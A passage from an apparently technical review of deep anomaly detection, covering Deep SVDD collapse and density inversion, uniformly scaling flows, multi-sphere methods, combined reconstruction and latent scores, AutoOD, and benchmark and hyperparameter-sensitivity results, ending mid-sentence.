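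The guarantee also does not cover gaps inside the hull. If normal inputs form two equal, symmetric groups around 0 and 10, an input of 5, in the gap between them, is equally close to both. Its weighted average is also 5, so its score is 0.

### Density inversion

Suppose the codes stay apart. Their order can still be wrong, because the centroid loss does not require likelier inputs to land closer to the centre. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove this with normal data from a standard bell curve in d dimensions, where d is at least 3. Put the centre at zero and map each input x to a code at distance

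1/(α‖x‖)

from it. They print the map as a single number, but the vector x/(α‖x‖²) has this length and makes the argument work. The centroid loss is the average squared distance. For this bell curve, the average of 1/‖x‖² is 1/(d − 2), so

loss = 1/(α²(d − 2)),

which α can make as small as you like. Yet inputs far from the middle of the bell curve, which are the least likely, land closest to the centre.

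With d = 3 and α = 10, the loss is 0.01. An input at distance 1 from the middle has a code at distance 0.1 from the centre, while a much less likely input at distance 4 has a code at distance 0.025. Except for the exact middle, ranking inputs from nearest to farthest from the centre therefore orders them from lowest to highest density.

The proof shows that a low loss guarantees nothing about the ranking, but it doesn't show that training finds such a map. A ReLU network that obeys the bans also cannot match the map everywhere. Doubling an input doubles its code, so as an input is scaled up, its code eventually moves away from c, unless the code is exactly zero.

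Some density inversion may be desirable. A network without biases gives the blank grey screen a code of zero, far from c, while typical static can land close to c. Distance to the centre can therefore flag an odd image that a density threshold would miss. Density inversion is an error only if anomalies are defined by low density, as Abu Zaid and colleagues define them.

They also trained Deep SVDD on simulated data from two overlapping bell curves, where the true density is known. In 2, 8, 32 and 128 dimensions, distance to the centre did not consistently fall as density rose.

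### A flow that cannot collapse

Abu Zaid and colleagues' main result is that one kind of density model has Deep SVDD's loss plus a term that prevents collapse. If a normalising flow f turns data into a simple distribution p₀, the density it gives an input is

p(x) = |det J(x)| · p₀(f(x)),

where |det J(x)| measures how much the flow stretches volume around x. Choose p₀ to be a bell curve centred at c with variance ½ in every direction, so that p₀(z) is proportional to exp(−‖z − c‖²). Taking negative logarithms gives

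−log p(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖² − log |det J(x)| + constant.

In a uniformly scaling flow, the determinant has the same size κ for every input. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the average of −log p(x) over the training data, which is now

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² − log κ + constant.

The average is the one-class loss. Squeezing the codes together makes κ small and −log κ large, so collapse no longer pays.

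The readings along the cold store's diagonal, which have mean 0 and variance 32, give a one-dimensional example. The flow multiplies each reading by a factor *a*, and the centre is at 0.

| a | One-class loss, 32a² | −log a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1/8 | 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.58 |
| 1/80 | 0.005 | 4.38 | 4.39 |

Deep SVDD's loss alone keeps falling as a shrinks, but the sum is lowest at a = 1/8, where the codes have the intended variance of ½.

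A constant determinant also rules out density inversion, at least for the density that the flow has learned, because a code farther from the centre always means a less likely input. If the flow has learned the density badly, the ranking will be wrong in the same way. The score also has the weaknesses of density, such as dependence on coordinates and trouble with atypical points of high density. For example, in a code of 1,000 numbers, normal inputs have an average squared distance of 500 from c, and almost none lie near c, where the density is highest.

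To keep the determinant constant, the network splits its input into parts u and v and replaces v with v + h(u), where h can be any network. Adding h(u) doesn't change volume, and subtracting it undoes the step. Many flows instead replace v with s(u)·v + h(u), which stretches different inputs by different amounts.

The main limitation is that a reversible map's code needs as many numbers as its input, which removes the compression that makes an autoencoder useful. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore also tried a variational autoencoder with a uniformly scaling flow on its short codes. The guarantees then hold only for the codes, and an unusual input can have an ordinary code, so the team added a reconstruction term to the score. This hybrid did not match specialised flow detectors on photographs of industrial products.

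They had more success when they modified three existing detectors, which run flows on features from pretrained image networks. MVTec AD and VisA are collections of product photographs with and without defects. The table gives AUROCs for whole images, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Detector | MVTec AD, original | MVTec AD, uniform scaling | VisA, original | VisA, uniform scaling |
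|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | 0.913 ± 0.015 | 0.910 ± 0.009 | 0.880 ± 0.017 | 0.877 ± 0.006 |
| U-Flow | 0.927 ± 0.046 | 0.945 ± 0.006 | 0.846 ± 0.067 | 0.856 ± 0.006 |
| CFlow | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.908 ± 0.011 | 0.825 ± 0.083 | 0.884 ± 0.009 |

At pixel level, the changes ranged from −0.001 to +0.025. The clearest benefit is stability. CFlow's large gain came from fixing failures in some runs. Its AUROC on metal nuts rose from 0.326 ± 0.426 to 0.993 ± 0.002. Abu Zaid and colleagues did not tune the detectors for each product, and the original detectors have higher published scores, so careful tuning might reduce the difference.

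The modified flows also contain extra linear layers. Without them, uniform scaling lowered FastFlow's AUROC on MVTec AD by 0.071, so a constant determinant alone doesn't always improve detection. Since every detector in the table is a flow, the experiment doesn't compare uniformly scaling flows with Deep SVDD.

### One centre or several

If normal codes form several groups, a ball around a single centre also covers the gaps between them. *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description* (2025) makes this objection to ordinary SVDD, and *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) finds large empty regions inside Deep SVDD's ball.

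A deep encoder can avoid the problem by mapping separate groups of normal inputs to the same centre. If normal inputs gather around −5 and 5, the encoder can output the absolute value, which puts both groups near a centre at 5. An input of 0, which lies between the groups, is then encoded as 0, at a squared distance of 25 from the centre. But an encoder that also maps inputs between the groups to 5 has an equally low loss, so a single centre can work but is not guaranteed to.

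*Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023), a method for astronomical objects, gives each known class its own centre and scores an input by the squared distance to the nearest centre. This requires class labels, which deep multi-sphere SVDD does not need. However, *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures* (2022) reports that training deep multi-sphere SVDD very often left only one sphere, even when the normal data had several groups.

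*Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) uses labels to keep the spheres apart. Each normal class has a centre cₖ and a radius Rₖ. The loss penalises members of a class that fall outside its sphere and members of other normal classes that fall inside it. The anomaly score is the smallest value of ‖f(x) − cₖ‖² − Rₖ² over all classes, so an input counts as normal if it lies inside any sphere.

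They trained on two or three classes at a time and used the rest as anomalies. These are average AUROCs over five combinations of normal classes:

| Images and number of normal classes | Deep SVDD, one centre | Deep multi-sphere SVDD, no labels | Labelled spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two | 0.915 | 0.911 | 0.968 |
| Clothing, two | 0.846 | 0.805 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, two | 0.521 | 0.698 | 0.903 |
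| Digits, three | 0.831 | 0.854 | 0.964 |
| Clothing, three | 0.731 | 0.812 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, three | 0.572 | 0.710 | 0.892 |

Yang and colleagues compute an AUROC for each normal class against the rest and average the results. If "the rest" includes the other normal classes, the average also rewards telling normal classes apart. An anomaly detector doesn't need to do this and a single centre can't, so the metric would give the labelled spheres an advantage beyond their labels.

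Comparing the two methods that don't use labels is fairer, though the same measure may favour several centres there too. Extra centres helped only on CIFAR-10 when there were two normal classes, but on all three collections when there were three. This fits the expectation that a single centre describes the data less well as the number of groups grows.

Extra centres do not stop an encoder from moving anomalies towards them. Yang and colleagues also trained on four groups of points in a plane and tested on an arc-shaped group that was not in the training data. A linear network kept the arc separate from the normal groups. A deep network sorted the normal points into the right groups 97% of the time and shrank the average radius from 0.64 to 0.29. However, it also moved the arc towards the spheres, and its AUROC for anomalies was only 0.578.

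## The same inputs scored under all four definitions

This example uses an autoencoder for pairs of numbers. Its encoder keeps only the first number, x₁, and its decoder returns (x₁, 0). Normal inputs lie on or very close to the horizontal axis. Their codes form two equally common groups, a tight one around −4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a loose one around +4 with a standard deviation of 2. The overall centre of the codes is 0.

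The table shows scores for four inputs using the formulas that Li and colleagues collected, except that the last column gives the squared distance instead of the penalty for falling outside a sphere. The KL values are calculated as if both groups had the same total membership.

| Input | Squared reconstruction error | Energy | Cluster KL term | Squared distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
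| (4, 0), centre of the loose group | 0 | 2.3 | 0.014 | 16 |
| (0, 0), midway between the groups | 0 | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 0), far along the axis | 0 | 34.3 | 0.054 | 400 |
| (4, 3), off the axis | 9 | 2.3 | 0.014 | 16 |

At code 4, the peak of the loose group, the density is about ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, so the energy is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. The tight group is 16 standard deviations away and adds almost nothing to the density. A code s standard deviations from the loose group's centre has an energy s²/2 higher than at the peak, an increase of 2 for code 0 and 32 for code 20.

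Only the reconstruction error separates (4, 3) from (4, 0). Both have the code 4, so any term that depends only on the code gives them the same value. For (20, 0), the reconstruction error is 0, but the energy and the distance from the centre are far above those of normal inputs.

The KL term is also highest for (20, 0), but this is of little use. The input (8, 0), an ordinary member of the loose group two standard deviations out, gets 0.068, so any threshold low enough to flag (20, 0) also flags (8, 0).

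The cluster and centroid terms rank the midpoint (0, 0) as the most normal of the four inputs. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, since about one in twenty members of the loose group lie at least as far from its centre as the midpoint does. The midpoint has an energy of 4.3, and about 2.7% of all normal codes have an energy at least that high, so Hyndman and colleagues' rule would flag it at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01. An input near −2, the emptiest place between the groups, is a clearer anomaly, with an energy of 6.7. Yet its squared distance from the overall centre is only 4, a quarter of the value at either group's centre.

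The table compares scoring rules rather than trained detectors, because the encoder is held fixed. Real methods train the encoder, and each regulariser would lead to different codes. For instance, training on the centroid loss might bring both groups to one centre and leave the midpoint outside.

### The four kinds of anomaly

The same autoencoder can illustrate global, local, clustered and dependency anomalies. Because the KL term ranks inputs poorly, the next table uses a different score for the cluster hypothesis: the distance to the nearest group, measured in that group's standard deviations. In the clustered case, 1% of the training inputs lie around (20, 0) with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fitted mixture has a third component centered on them.

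| Input | Squared reconstruction error | Energy | Standard deviations from the nearest group | Squared distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0), normal | 0 | 4.3 | 2 | 64 |
| (20, 0), global | 0 | 34.3 | 8 | 400 |
| (−6, 0), local | 0 | 8.9 | 4 | 36 |
| (20, 0), clustered | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 392 |
| (4, 3), dependency | 9 | 2.3 | 0 | 16 |

No column ranks all four anomalies above the normal input. A single centre misses the local anomaly, which is closer to 0 than (8, 0) is. It detects the clustered anomaly because the cluster is only 1% of the data and moves the centre only from 0 to 0.2. By contrast, the energy at (20, 0) drops from 34.3 to 4.8 once the mixture has a component there.

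The reconstruction column looks worse than it usually would because three of the anomalies lie exactly on the axis. With many features, an extreme value in a random direction would nearly always fall outside the decoder's range.

The input (4, 3) is only loosely a dependency anomaly, because a second value of 3 is unusual by itself. Rotating all the data by 45 degrees gives a clearer example. Normal inputs then lie along the diagonal, and (4, 3) becomes about (0.7, 4.9). Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from the loose group's average of 2.8, so only the combination is unusual. The scores stay the same because rotation preserves distances.

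Tests with planted anomalies mostly agree with these results. Han and colleagues found the local outlier factor best on local anomalies and the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour best on global ones. A one-class support vector machine, a close relative of SVDD, did best on clustered anomalies, where the local outlier factor did poorly. The nearest-neighbour distance also did best on dependency anomalies, which the energy column misses. The two results are consistent because those detectors used all the features, while density misses (4, 3) only after the encoder has discarded x₂.

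Most detectors can fail on clustered anomalies. *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (2026) reports AUROCs close to 0.5 for most of the methods it compared on two data sets that contained only clustered anomalies. Han and colleagues found that a few labelled examples were enough to beat the best unsupervised method on clustered anomalies, because these anomalies resemble one another. On the other three kinds of anomaly, most methods that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised method.

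Local anomalies are hard for a different reason. Many land among normal inputs, even at Han and colleagues' fivefold covariance. With a single bell-shaped feature, the best possible detector would reach an AUROC of only (2/π) · arctan √5 ≈ 0.73, although more features make the task easier. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), a detector based on the density under a normalising flow was best or tied for best among seven deep detectors on every kind of anomaly except local.

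### Reconstruction error plus Mahalanobis distance

Since (20, 0) and (4, 3) each escape one type of term, an obvious remedy is to add the two. Denouden and colleagues score an input by

D(f(x)) / s_D + error(x) / s_E,

where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean training code, and s_D and s_E are the standard deviations of the two terms on held-out normal images. This keeps either term from dominating and needs no known anomalies.

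To apply the score to the example, suppose x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.5 in normal inputs, since s_E would be zero if it never varied. The normal input (4, 0) then scores 2.8, while the anomalies (20, 0) and (4, 3) score 14.2 and 28.3. The midpoint scores 0, the lowest possible value, because the code term still has a single centre.

Denouden and colleagues trained on one handwritten digit at a time, with the other nine as anomalies, and tried ten code lengths. These are the AUROCs for the digit 2:

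| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

The combined score stays above 0.9 for every length from 4 to 64, while the error alone drops to about 0.7. This matters more than the gain at the best length, because the best length is hard to know in advance.

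The extra term can also hurt performance, as it did with the digit 5 as the normal class and a two-number code, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802. It also hurt at the largest sizes, perhaps because a covariance over 798 features has more than 300,000 distinct entries to estimate from only about 5,000 training images per digit.

### Comparing the error with its neighbours' errors

The motivating example for *ARES* is a factory that is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. Weekday records are varied and hard to reconstruct, so they cause false alarms. A little activity on a Sunday is anomalous but barely raises the reconstruction error. Similarly, for handwritten digits, an error of 0.06 is high for a 1 but low for an 8.

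The method finds the ten training inputs whose codes are nearest to the input's code and subtracts their median error from the input's error. It then adds half the local outlier factor of the input's code. The table gives AUROCs for the parts of this score and for the full score.

| Normal data | Plain error | Adjusted error | Local outlier factor of the code | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One handwritten digit | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
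| Nine handwritten digits | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| Sound operation of a milling machine | 0.712 | 0.687 | 0.871 | 0.895 |
| All but one class of electric current signals | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.705 | 0.698 |

With nine normal digits, nearly all of the improvement comes from the density of the codes. The adjusted error improves on the plain error by only 0.020, and combining it with the local outlier factor is barely better than using the local outlier factor alone. On the current signals, including the adjusted error makes the combined score slightly worse.

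The adjustment subtracts the typical error but ignores how much errors vary, so it can score an ordinary input above an unusual one. Suppose x₂ has a standard deviation of 3 in the loose group and 0.1 in the tight one. Then (4, 3) is one standard deviation off the axis and (−4, 1) is ten. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, and subtracting the local medians gives about 4.9 and 1.0, so (4, 3) scores higher. Dividing the squared errors by the local variance instead would give 1 and 100, which puts (−4, 1) higher.

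The dependence on neighbours also makes the method sensitive to anomalies in the training data. When anomalies made up 0.5% of the training data for the nine-digit test, the AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.684, because a test anomaly's ten neighbours could now include other anomalies. Using 500 neighbours raised the AUROC to 0.814.

### Mean-shift scoring

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *MSS-PAE*, do divide by a variance. For each feature, their probabilistic autoencoder outputs both a reconstructed value μ and a variance σ², which is large where the training data are noisy. The score adds up

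α(x − μ)²/σ² + (1 − α) log σ²

over all features. A small α gives more weight to the variance itself, which helps if anomalies in the training data have left the network uncertain about them.

Their second idea, mean-shift scoring, targets anomalies that the network copies too well:

1. Find the k training inputs nearest to x.
2. Average them together with x, and repeat this up to three times if desired.
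3. Compare the reconstruction of x with this average instead of with x.

Suppose the four training inputs nearest to (20, 0) are all close to (8, 0). The average is then (10.4, 0), but the reconstruction is still (20, 0), so the squared distance rises from 0 to 92.

The same step can hide an anomaly that the plain error detects. If the four nearest neighbours of (4, 3) are at (4, 0), averaging the point with them gives (4, 0.6). The reconstruction is (4, 0), so the score falls from 9 to 0.36. Tan and colleagues expect the reconstructions of outliers to stray in random directions, which would keep such scores high. But an autoencoder that replaces a scratch with a clean surface moves the input towards the normal data, just as the averaging does.

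On 32 tabular data sets, the average AUROCs were:

| Autoencoder | Ordinary score | With mean-shift scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| Probabilistic | 0.868 | 0.889 |

The mean shift evidently helps more often than it hurts, though it adds little once the network predicts variances. On the glass dataset, the shift lowered the probabilistic autoencoder's AUROC from 0.980 to 0.853. Tan and colleagues chose α, k and the number of repetitions using labelled validation data. The glass dataset contains only nine anomalies, so its validation set had about two.

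### Inputs that pass both terms

An anomaly that passes both a reconstruction test and a code test has to resemble a normal input fairly closely, provided the code test is sound. Suppose an anomaly x and a normal input x′ have the same code z. The decoder gives both the same output g(z), so

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − g(z)‖ + ‖x′ − g(z)‖.

If both errors are small, x is close to x′. Codes rarely match exactly, so the argument also needs a decoder that doesn't turn a small change in the code into a large change in the output.

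A combined score can still miss an anomaly in three ways. The anomaly may be close to a normal input in the chosen distance but differ in meaning, as a 9 can differ from a 4 by a few pixels. Its code may be one that the second term wrongly scores as normal, like the midpoint under the Mahalanobis distance. Or the training data may contain similar anomalies, in which case x′ may itself be one of sixty crooked labels.

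Adding another term can help with the first of these if the user knows which relationships matter. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) combines reconstruction error and distance from the mean code with a check that the door's signals are consistent with one another. It uses normal validation data to put all three on a common scale.

### When a second term makes the score worse

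For the attacks that simple sensor limits miss, Apartsin and Aperstein also tested the two parts of a score separately and as a plain sum. These are the AUROCs:

| System | Reconstruction term | Latent term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water distribution | 0.490 | 0.663 | 0.494 |
| Industrial control | 0.689 | 0.760 | 0.689 |

The sum does about as well as the reconstruction term alone, which suggests that this term had the larger scale and dominated the sum. Their detector therefore fits the reconstruction term on the first 80% of the normal record and drops it if the 95th percentile of its scores is more than 1.5 times as high on the remaining 20%. The ratio was 5.24 for the water system and 1.17 for industrial control. This test needs no known attacks, but it measures only whether the term is stable on normal data, not whether it detects attacks.

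Putting scores on a common scale doesn't guarantee that combining them will improve detection either. Niimi (2026), in *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection*, replaced each detector's scores with percentile ranks and averaged the autoencoder's ranks with those of one other detector at a time. On bank marketing data, the autoencoder alone had an AUROC of 0.731. Adding Deep SVDD lowered it to 0.712, and adding the local outlier factor lowered it to 0.716. Both added detectors were weaker than the autoencoder on their own, and an equal average weights a weak detector as heavily as a strong one.

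The energy from a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that learns how likely each combination of features is, was also slightly weaker alone, at 0.713, but adding it raised the AUROC to 0.745. It must therefore have ranked some inputs correctly that the autoencoder got wrong. But the "anomalies" in this data set were customers who had signed up for a term deposit, and it isn't obvious that they are anomalous under any of the four definitions.

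## What experiments show about choosing a definition

Li and colleagues built AutoOD to pick a definition by trial and error. A controller, which is a small neural network, proposes a definition, a distance and an architecture. AutoOD trains the resulting detector on normal images, measures how well it finds anomalies in a validation set, and returns the result to the controller as a reward. The controller then proposes more designs like the successful ones. It also receives a bonus for unfamiliar designs, so that the search does not narrow too early.

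### What AutoOD chose

Separate searches on five image collections ended with these designs:

| Normal images | Definition | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Reconstruction | l1 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Cluster | l2,1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Centroid | l2,1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | Reconstruction | l2,1 |
| MVTec AD product photographs | Reconstruction | l2,1 and SSIM |

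No search ended with density. If each image forms one group under l2,1, the Tiny-ImageNet design ranks images exactly as a plain autoencoder would.

For the first four collections, Li and colleagues took the anomalies from other image collections or from random noise. These are some of the AUROCs, next to those of two existing methods, MSP and ODIN:

| Normal images | Anomalies | AutoOD | MSP | ODIN |
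|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.999 | 0.929 | 0.729 |
| CIFAR-10 | Digits | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.726 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.800 | 0.752 | 0.856 |

AutoOD's detectors are almost perfect when the anomalies are a different kind of picture from the normal images, but much worse when both are photographs. ODIN is better than they are at detecting images from LSUN, which contains scenes such as bedrooms and churches.

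### Why the search does not compare the definitions

The winning designs differ in definition, distance and architecture at once. Li and colleagues do not report the best design under each losing definition, so density might have lost by 0.001 or by 0.3. Some density designs may also have failed to train, because the latent code of a convolutional autoencoder often has hundreds of numbers, too many for the covariances in DAGMM's energy.

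On photographs of 15 products, AutoOD's design has an average pixel-level AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.81 for a handcrafted autoencoder. Both use the reconstruction definition of an anomaly, so the difference must come from other design choices.

The CIFAR-10 design includes the centroid term and uses sigmoid units in all three of its listed layers, although Ruff and colleagues ruled out such units for Deep SVDD. The reconstruction distance probably prevents collapse, so the design's success is weak evidence of how the centroid term would perform alone.

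The search also relied on labelled anomalies. For the product photographs, Li and colleagues used half of the published test set for validation and reported the best design that each search found. In one check, which used clothing as normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs as anomalies, the designs had a mean AUROC of about 0.91 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The best design reached 0.985 when the search included a small bonus for unfamiliar designs and 0.965 without it. Because the designs varied so much, a repeated search could well end with a different definition.

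MSP and ODIN both use a classifier trained on the normal images, which requires class labels. MSP flags an image if the classifier gives no class a high probability. ODIN rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters the image to make the difference between normal and anomalous images clearer. Neither method uses any of the four definitions. The comparison therefore shows that autoencoders can perform comparably to classifier-based methods, but it does not test one definition against another.

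### One autoencoder with different second terms

A better test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the loss and the score. *Targeted collapse regularized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (Ghafourian, Shui and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called Toll, which adds β times the length of the latent code to both the loss and the score. The added term is a centroid term with the centre at zero.

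With one digit as the normal class and the other nine as anomalies, the average AUROC rose from 0.947 at β = 0 to 0.984 at β = 1,000. The gain varied a lot between digits. With 8 as the normal class, the AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.973, while with 1 it stayed at 0.999.

Yamaç and colleagues later trained the same autoencoder on five data sets, first without the code term and then with their push-pull loss. CIFAR-100 consists of photographs in 20 broad classes, and Arrhythmia is a table of 452 heart records. The figures are F1 scores for Arrhythmia and AUROCs for the other data sets.

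| Data set | Reconstruction only | Toll | Push-pull | Push-pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.947 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Clothing | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.686 | 0.689 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.608 | 0.600 | 0.677 | 0.708 |

The centroid term helped most on the digits and hardly at all on CIFAR-10. AutoOD, by contrast, selected reconstruction for the digits and centroid for CIFAR-10. The tasks differ, since AutoOD treats all ten classes as normal and takes its anomalies from elsewhere. The best definition therefore depends on the anomalies as well as on the normal data.

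The Arrhythmia results are based on very few cases. The test set has about 90 records, of which about 13 are anomalies, so finding one more anomaly raises F1 by about 0.08. Reconstruction alone found about 7.9 of the anomalies on average, and the two-stage version found about 9.2.

### Figures copied from paper to paper

Yamaç and colleagues also list results for many published detectors, including these:

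| Detector | CIFAR-10, average AUROC | Arrhythmia, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 0.544 | 0.498 |
| Isolation forest | 0.555 | 0.530 |
| Memory-augmented autoencoder | 0.585 | 0.511 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.648 | 0.348 |
| Toll | 0.696 | 0.600 |
| Push-pull, two stages | 0.717 | 0.708 |

Only the bottom row of the table comes from new experiments. The other rows match the tables that Ghafourian and colleagues published in 2023, and the CIFAR-10 figure for Deep SVDD dates from 2018. The detectors therefore differ in architecture and tuning as well as in definition, so the definitions alone may not explain why density ranks last and centroid ranks in the middle on CIFAR-10.

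Those differences can be as large as the ones in the table. In 2018, Ruff and colleagues' plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.594 on the same CIFAR-10 task. Yamaç and colleagues' plain autoencoder reached 0.690. Both score inputs by reconstruction error, yet their AUROCs differ almost as much as those of DAGMM and Deep SVDD.

Part of the improvement may come from how Ghafourian's and Yamaç's teams chose the network. Both tested it on validation data every 20 training steps and kept the best version. For CIFAR-10, the validation set has 10,000 images from all ten classes, so it includes about 9,000 labelled anomalies of the same kinds as in the test set, which few users have.

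Results also differ widely between classes, which the averages don't show. A variational autoencoder did much better than Deep SVDD with birds as the normal class (0.679 against 0.508) and much worse with trucks (0.386 against 0.731). A different selection of classes could change which method has the higher average.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

In 2020, Škvára and colleagues compared 24 methods on tabular data and 12 on images. To give every method an equal chance, they tried up to 100 random combinations of settings for each method on each data set, training about 1.36 million models in total.

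The experiments used two procedures to select settings. The first put half of the anomalies in the validation set and kept the settings with the highest AUROC on that set. The second used a validation set with only normal data. Older methods got default settings, and deep methods got the settings that gave the validation data the lowest anomaly scores.

The table shows average ranks on the 40 tabular data sets when the validation set included anomalies. An average rank of 1 would mean a method came first on every data set.

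| Detector | Closest definition | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Centroid | 2.9 |
| Variational autoencoder | Reconstruction | 6.5 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | Density | 8.4 |
| Local outlier factor | Density, relative to neighbours | 11.4 |
| Deep SVDD | Centroid | 16.2 |
| DAGMM | Density | 19.8 |

Methods with the same definition can rank far apart. The one-class support vector machine ranked first, while its relative Deep SVDD ranked near the bottom. Škvára and colleagues describe the support vector machine as estimating a level of density, so the labels in the middle column are debatable.

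Tuning accounted for much of the method's success. Fixing two of its settings at common values worsened its average rank from 2.9 to 8.1 and lowered its AUROC by 0.06 on average. Earlier comparisons had mostly used such fixed values, which may explain why the method did worse in them.

The ranking of methods could even reverse depending on how their settings were chosen. On images with semantic anomalies, when labelled anomalies were used to choose settings, the best method was a type of generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Without labelled anomalies, it came last and Deep SVDD came first. Škvára and colleagues suspect that choosing settings with many labelled anomalies is close to training a classifier on them.

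Many of the differences in rank were also too small to be statistically significant. If the average ranks stayed the same, it would take another 51 data sets to show that the support vector machine was better than the variational autoencoder.

A joke detector for CIFAR-10 treats aeroplanes as the normal class and scores a picture by how few blue pixels it has. Its AUROC was 0.68, higher than the 0.617 published for Deep SVDD on that class. A good AUROC on such a task therefore does not show that a detector has learned what an aeroplane looks like.

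Han and colleagues' ADBench likewise found no clear winner among unsupervised algorithms in 2022, and the successful detectors of 2025 and 2026 use different definitions of an anomaly. The flow-matching detector has no autoencoder, while the normalising flow, which scores inputs by density, did well on most kinds of anomaly. DAGMM's poor results are therefore weak evidence against the density hypothesis.

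With *OOD-RL-Bench*, from July 2026, such comparisons have also spread to learning agents, which neither Škvára's nor Han's team covered.

### Settings matter more than the definition

In *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection*, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) trained more than 35,000 models to measure how much a detector's results depend on its hyperparameters. These are settings the user fixes before training, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the length of training.

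The main test used handwritten 4s as normal data and the other digits as anomalies. Each detector trained once on 4s alone and once on a mixture with about 10% anomalies. The table gives the lowest, average and highest AUROC over all settings. GANomaly combines an autoencoder with adversarial training.

| Detector | Number of settings | Clean training data | Contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|---|
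| Plain autoencoder | 81 | 0.874, 0.931, 0.982 | 0.763, 0.857, 0.912 |
| Robust deep autoencoder | 324 | 0.818, 0.889, 0.960 | 0.623, 0.863, 0.934 |
| Deep SVDD | 864 | 0.758, 0.924, 0.966 | 0.675, 0.817, 0.917 |
| GANomaly | 162 | 0.175, 0.789, 0.957 | 0.291, 0.672, 0.866 |

On clean data, the averages for the plain autoencoder and Deep SVDD differ by only 0.007, while the gap between the best and worst settings is 0.11 for the autoencoder and 0.21 for Deep SVDD. The choice of settings therefore mattered more than the choice between these two definitions. Ding and colleagues did not set out to rank the detectors, and they tried different settings for each, so small differences between rows mean little.

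They also found that published results tend to overstate performance. With cars from CIFAR-10 as the normal class, the published AUROC of Deep SVDD was 0.659, but the average over 864 settings was 0.605. For GANomaly, with the digit 4 as the anomaly, the figures were 0.795 and 0.668. In some of the papers they surveyed, important settings had been chosen by looking at the test data.

### How detectors cope with contamination

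Contamination lowered the average AUROC of all four detectors in the table. The robust deep autoencoder, which is designed to resist contamination, fell the least (0.026), but it ended only slightly ahead of the plain autoencoder, which fell by 0.074. Deep SVDD fell by 0.107, probably because its loss function pulls every training code towards the centre, including those of the anomalies. However, the contaminated versions were tested on their own training data and the clean ones on new data, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

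Nkashama and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2022 tests on network traffic. DUAD's data cleaning limited the damage from contaminated training data on two data sets but hardly helped on the most realistic one, where both DUAD and the plain autoencoder performed poorly even when trained on clean data.

### Why the training loss cannot choose

Keeping the detector with the lowest loss, as a user without labelled anomalies might do, can be worse than picking at random. When Ding and colleagues chose among settings of the same detector this way, the chosen setting often performed much worse than the average over all settings.

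Some changes can lower the loss but harm detection, such as making an autoencoder's code too long or letting Deep SVDD collapse.

Comparing definitions is even harder because their losses have different units. A mean squared error of 0.02 cannot be compared with an energy of 3.1. A common scale would not help either, as the cold store with two thermometers shows. PCA keeps one number for each pair of readings, and the centre of the normal codes is 0.

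| Reading | Squared reconstruction error | Squared distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| All four normal readings | 2 | 32 |
| (4, −4), the thermometers disagree | 32 | 0 |
| (40, 40), the cooling has failed | 0 | 3,200 |

If all future faults are disagreements between the thermometers, reconstruction error has an AUROC of 1 and distance from the centre has an AUROC of 0. If all future faults are cooling failures, the results are reversed. The normal readings are the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from them alone which definition will work better.

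Normal data can still show how many false alarms a threshold causes, but not how many anomalies the detector will miss.

### Averaging instead of choosing

An ensemble averages the scores of several detectors, so the user doesn't have to choose among them. Ding and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over all its settings, and in every case the ensemble did better than the average single model. With contaminated data, the Deep SVDD ensemble reached 0.931, higher than its best single setting.

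Training hundreds of networks is slow, so they designed a faster ensemble of autoencoders called ROBOD. It saves time in two ways:

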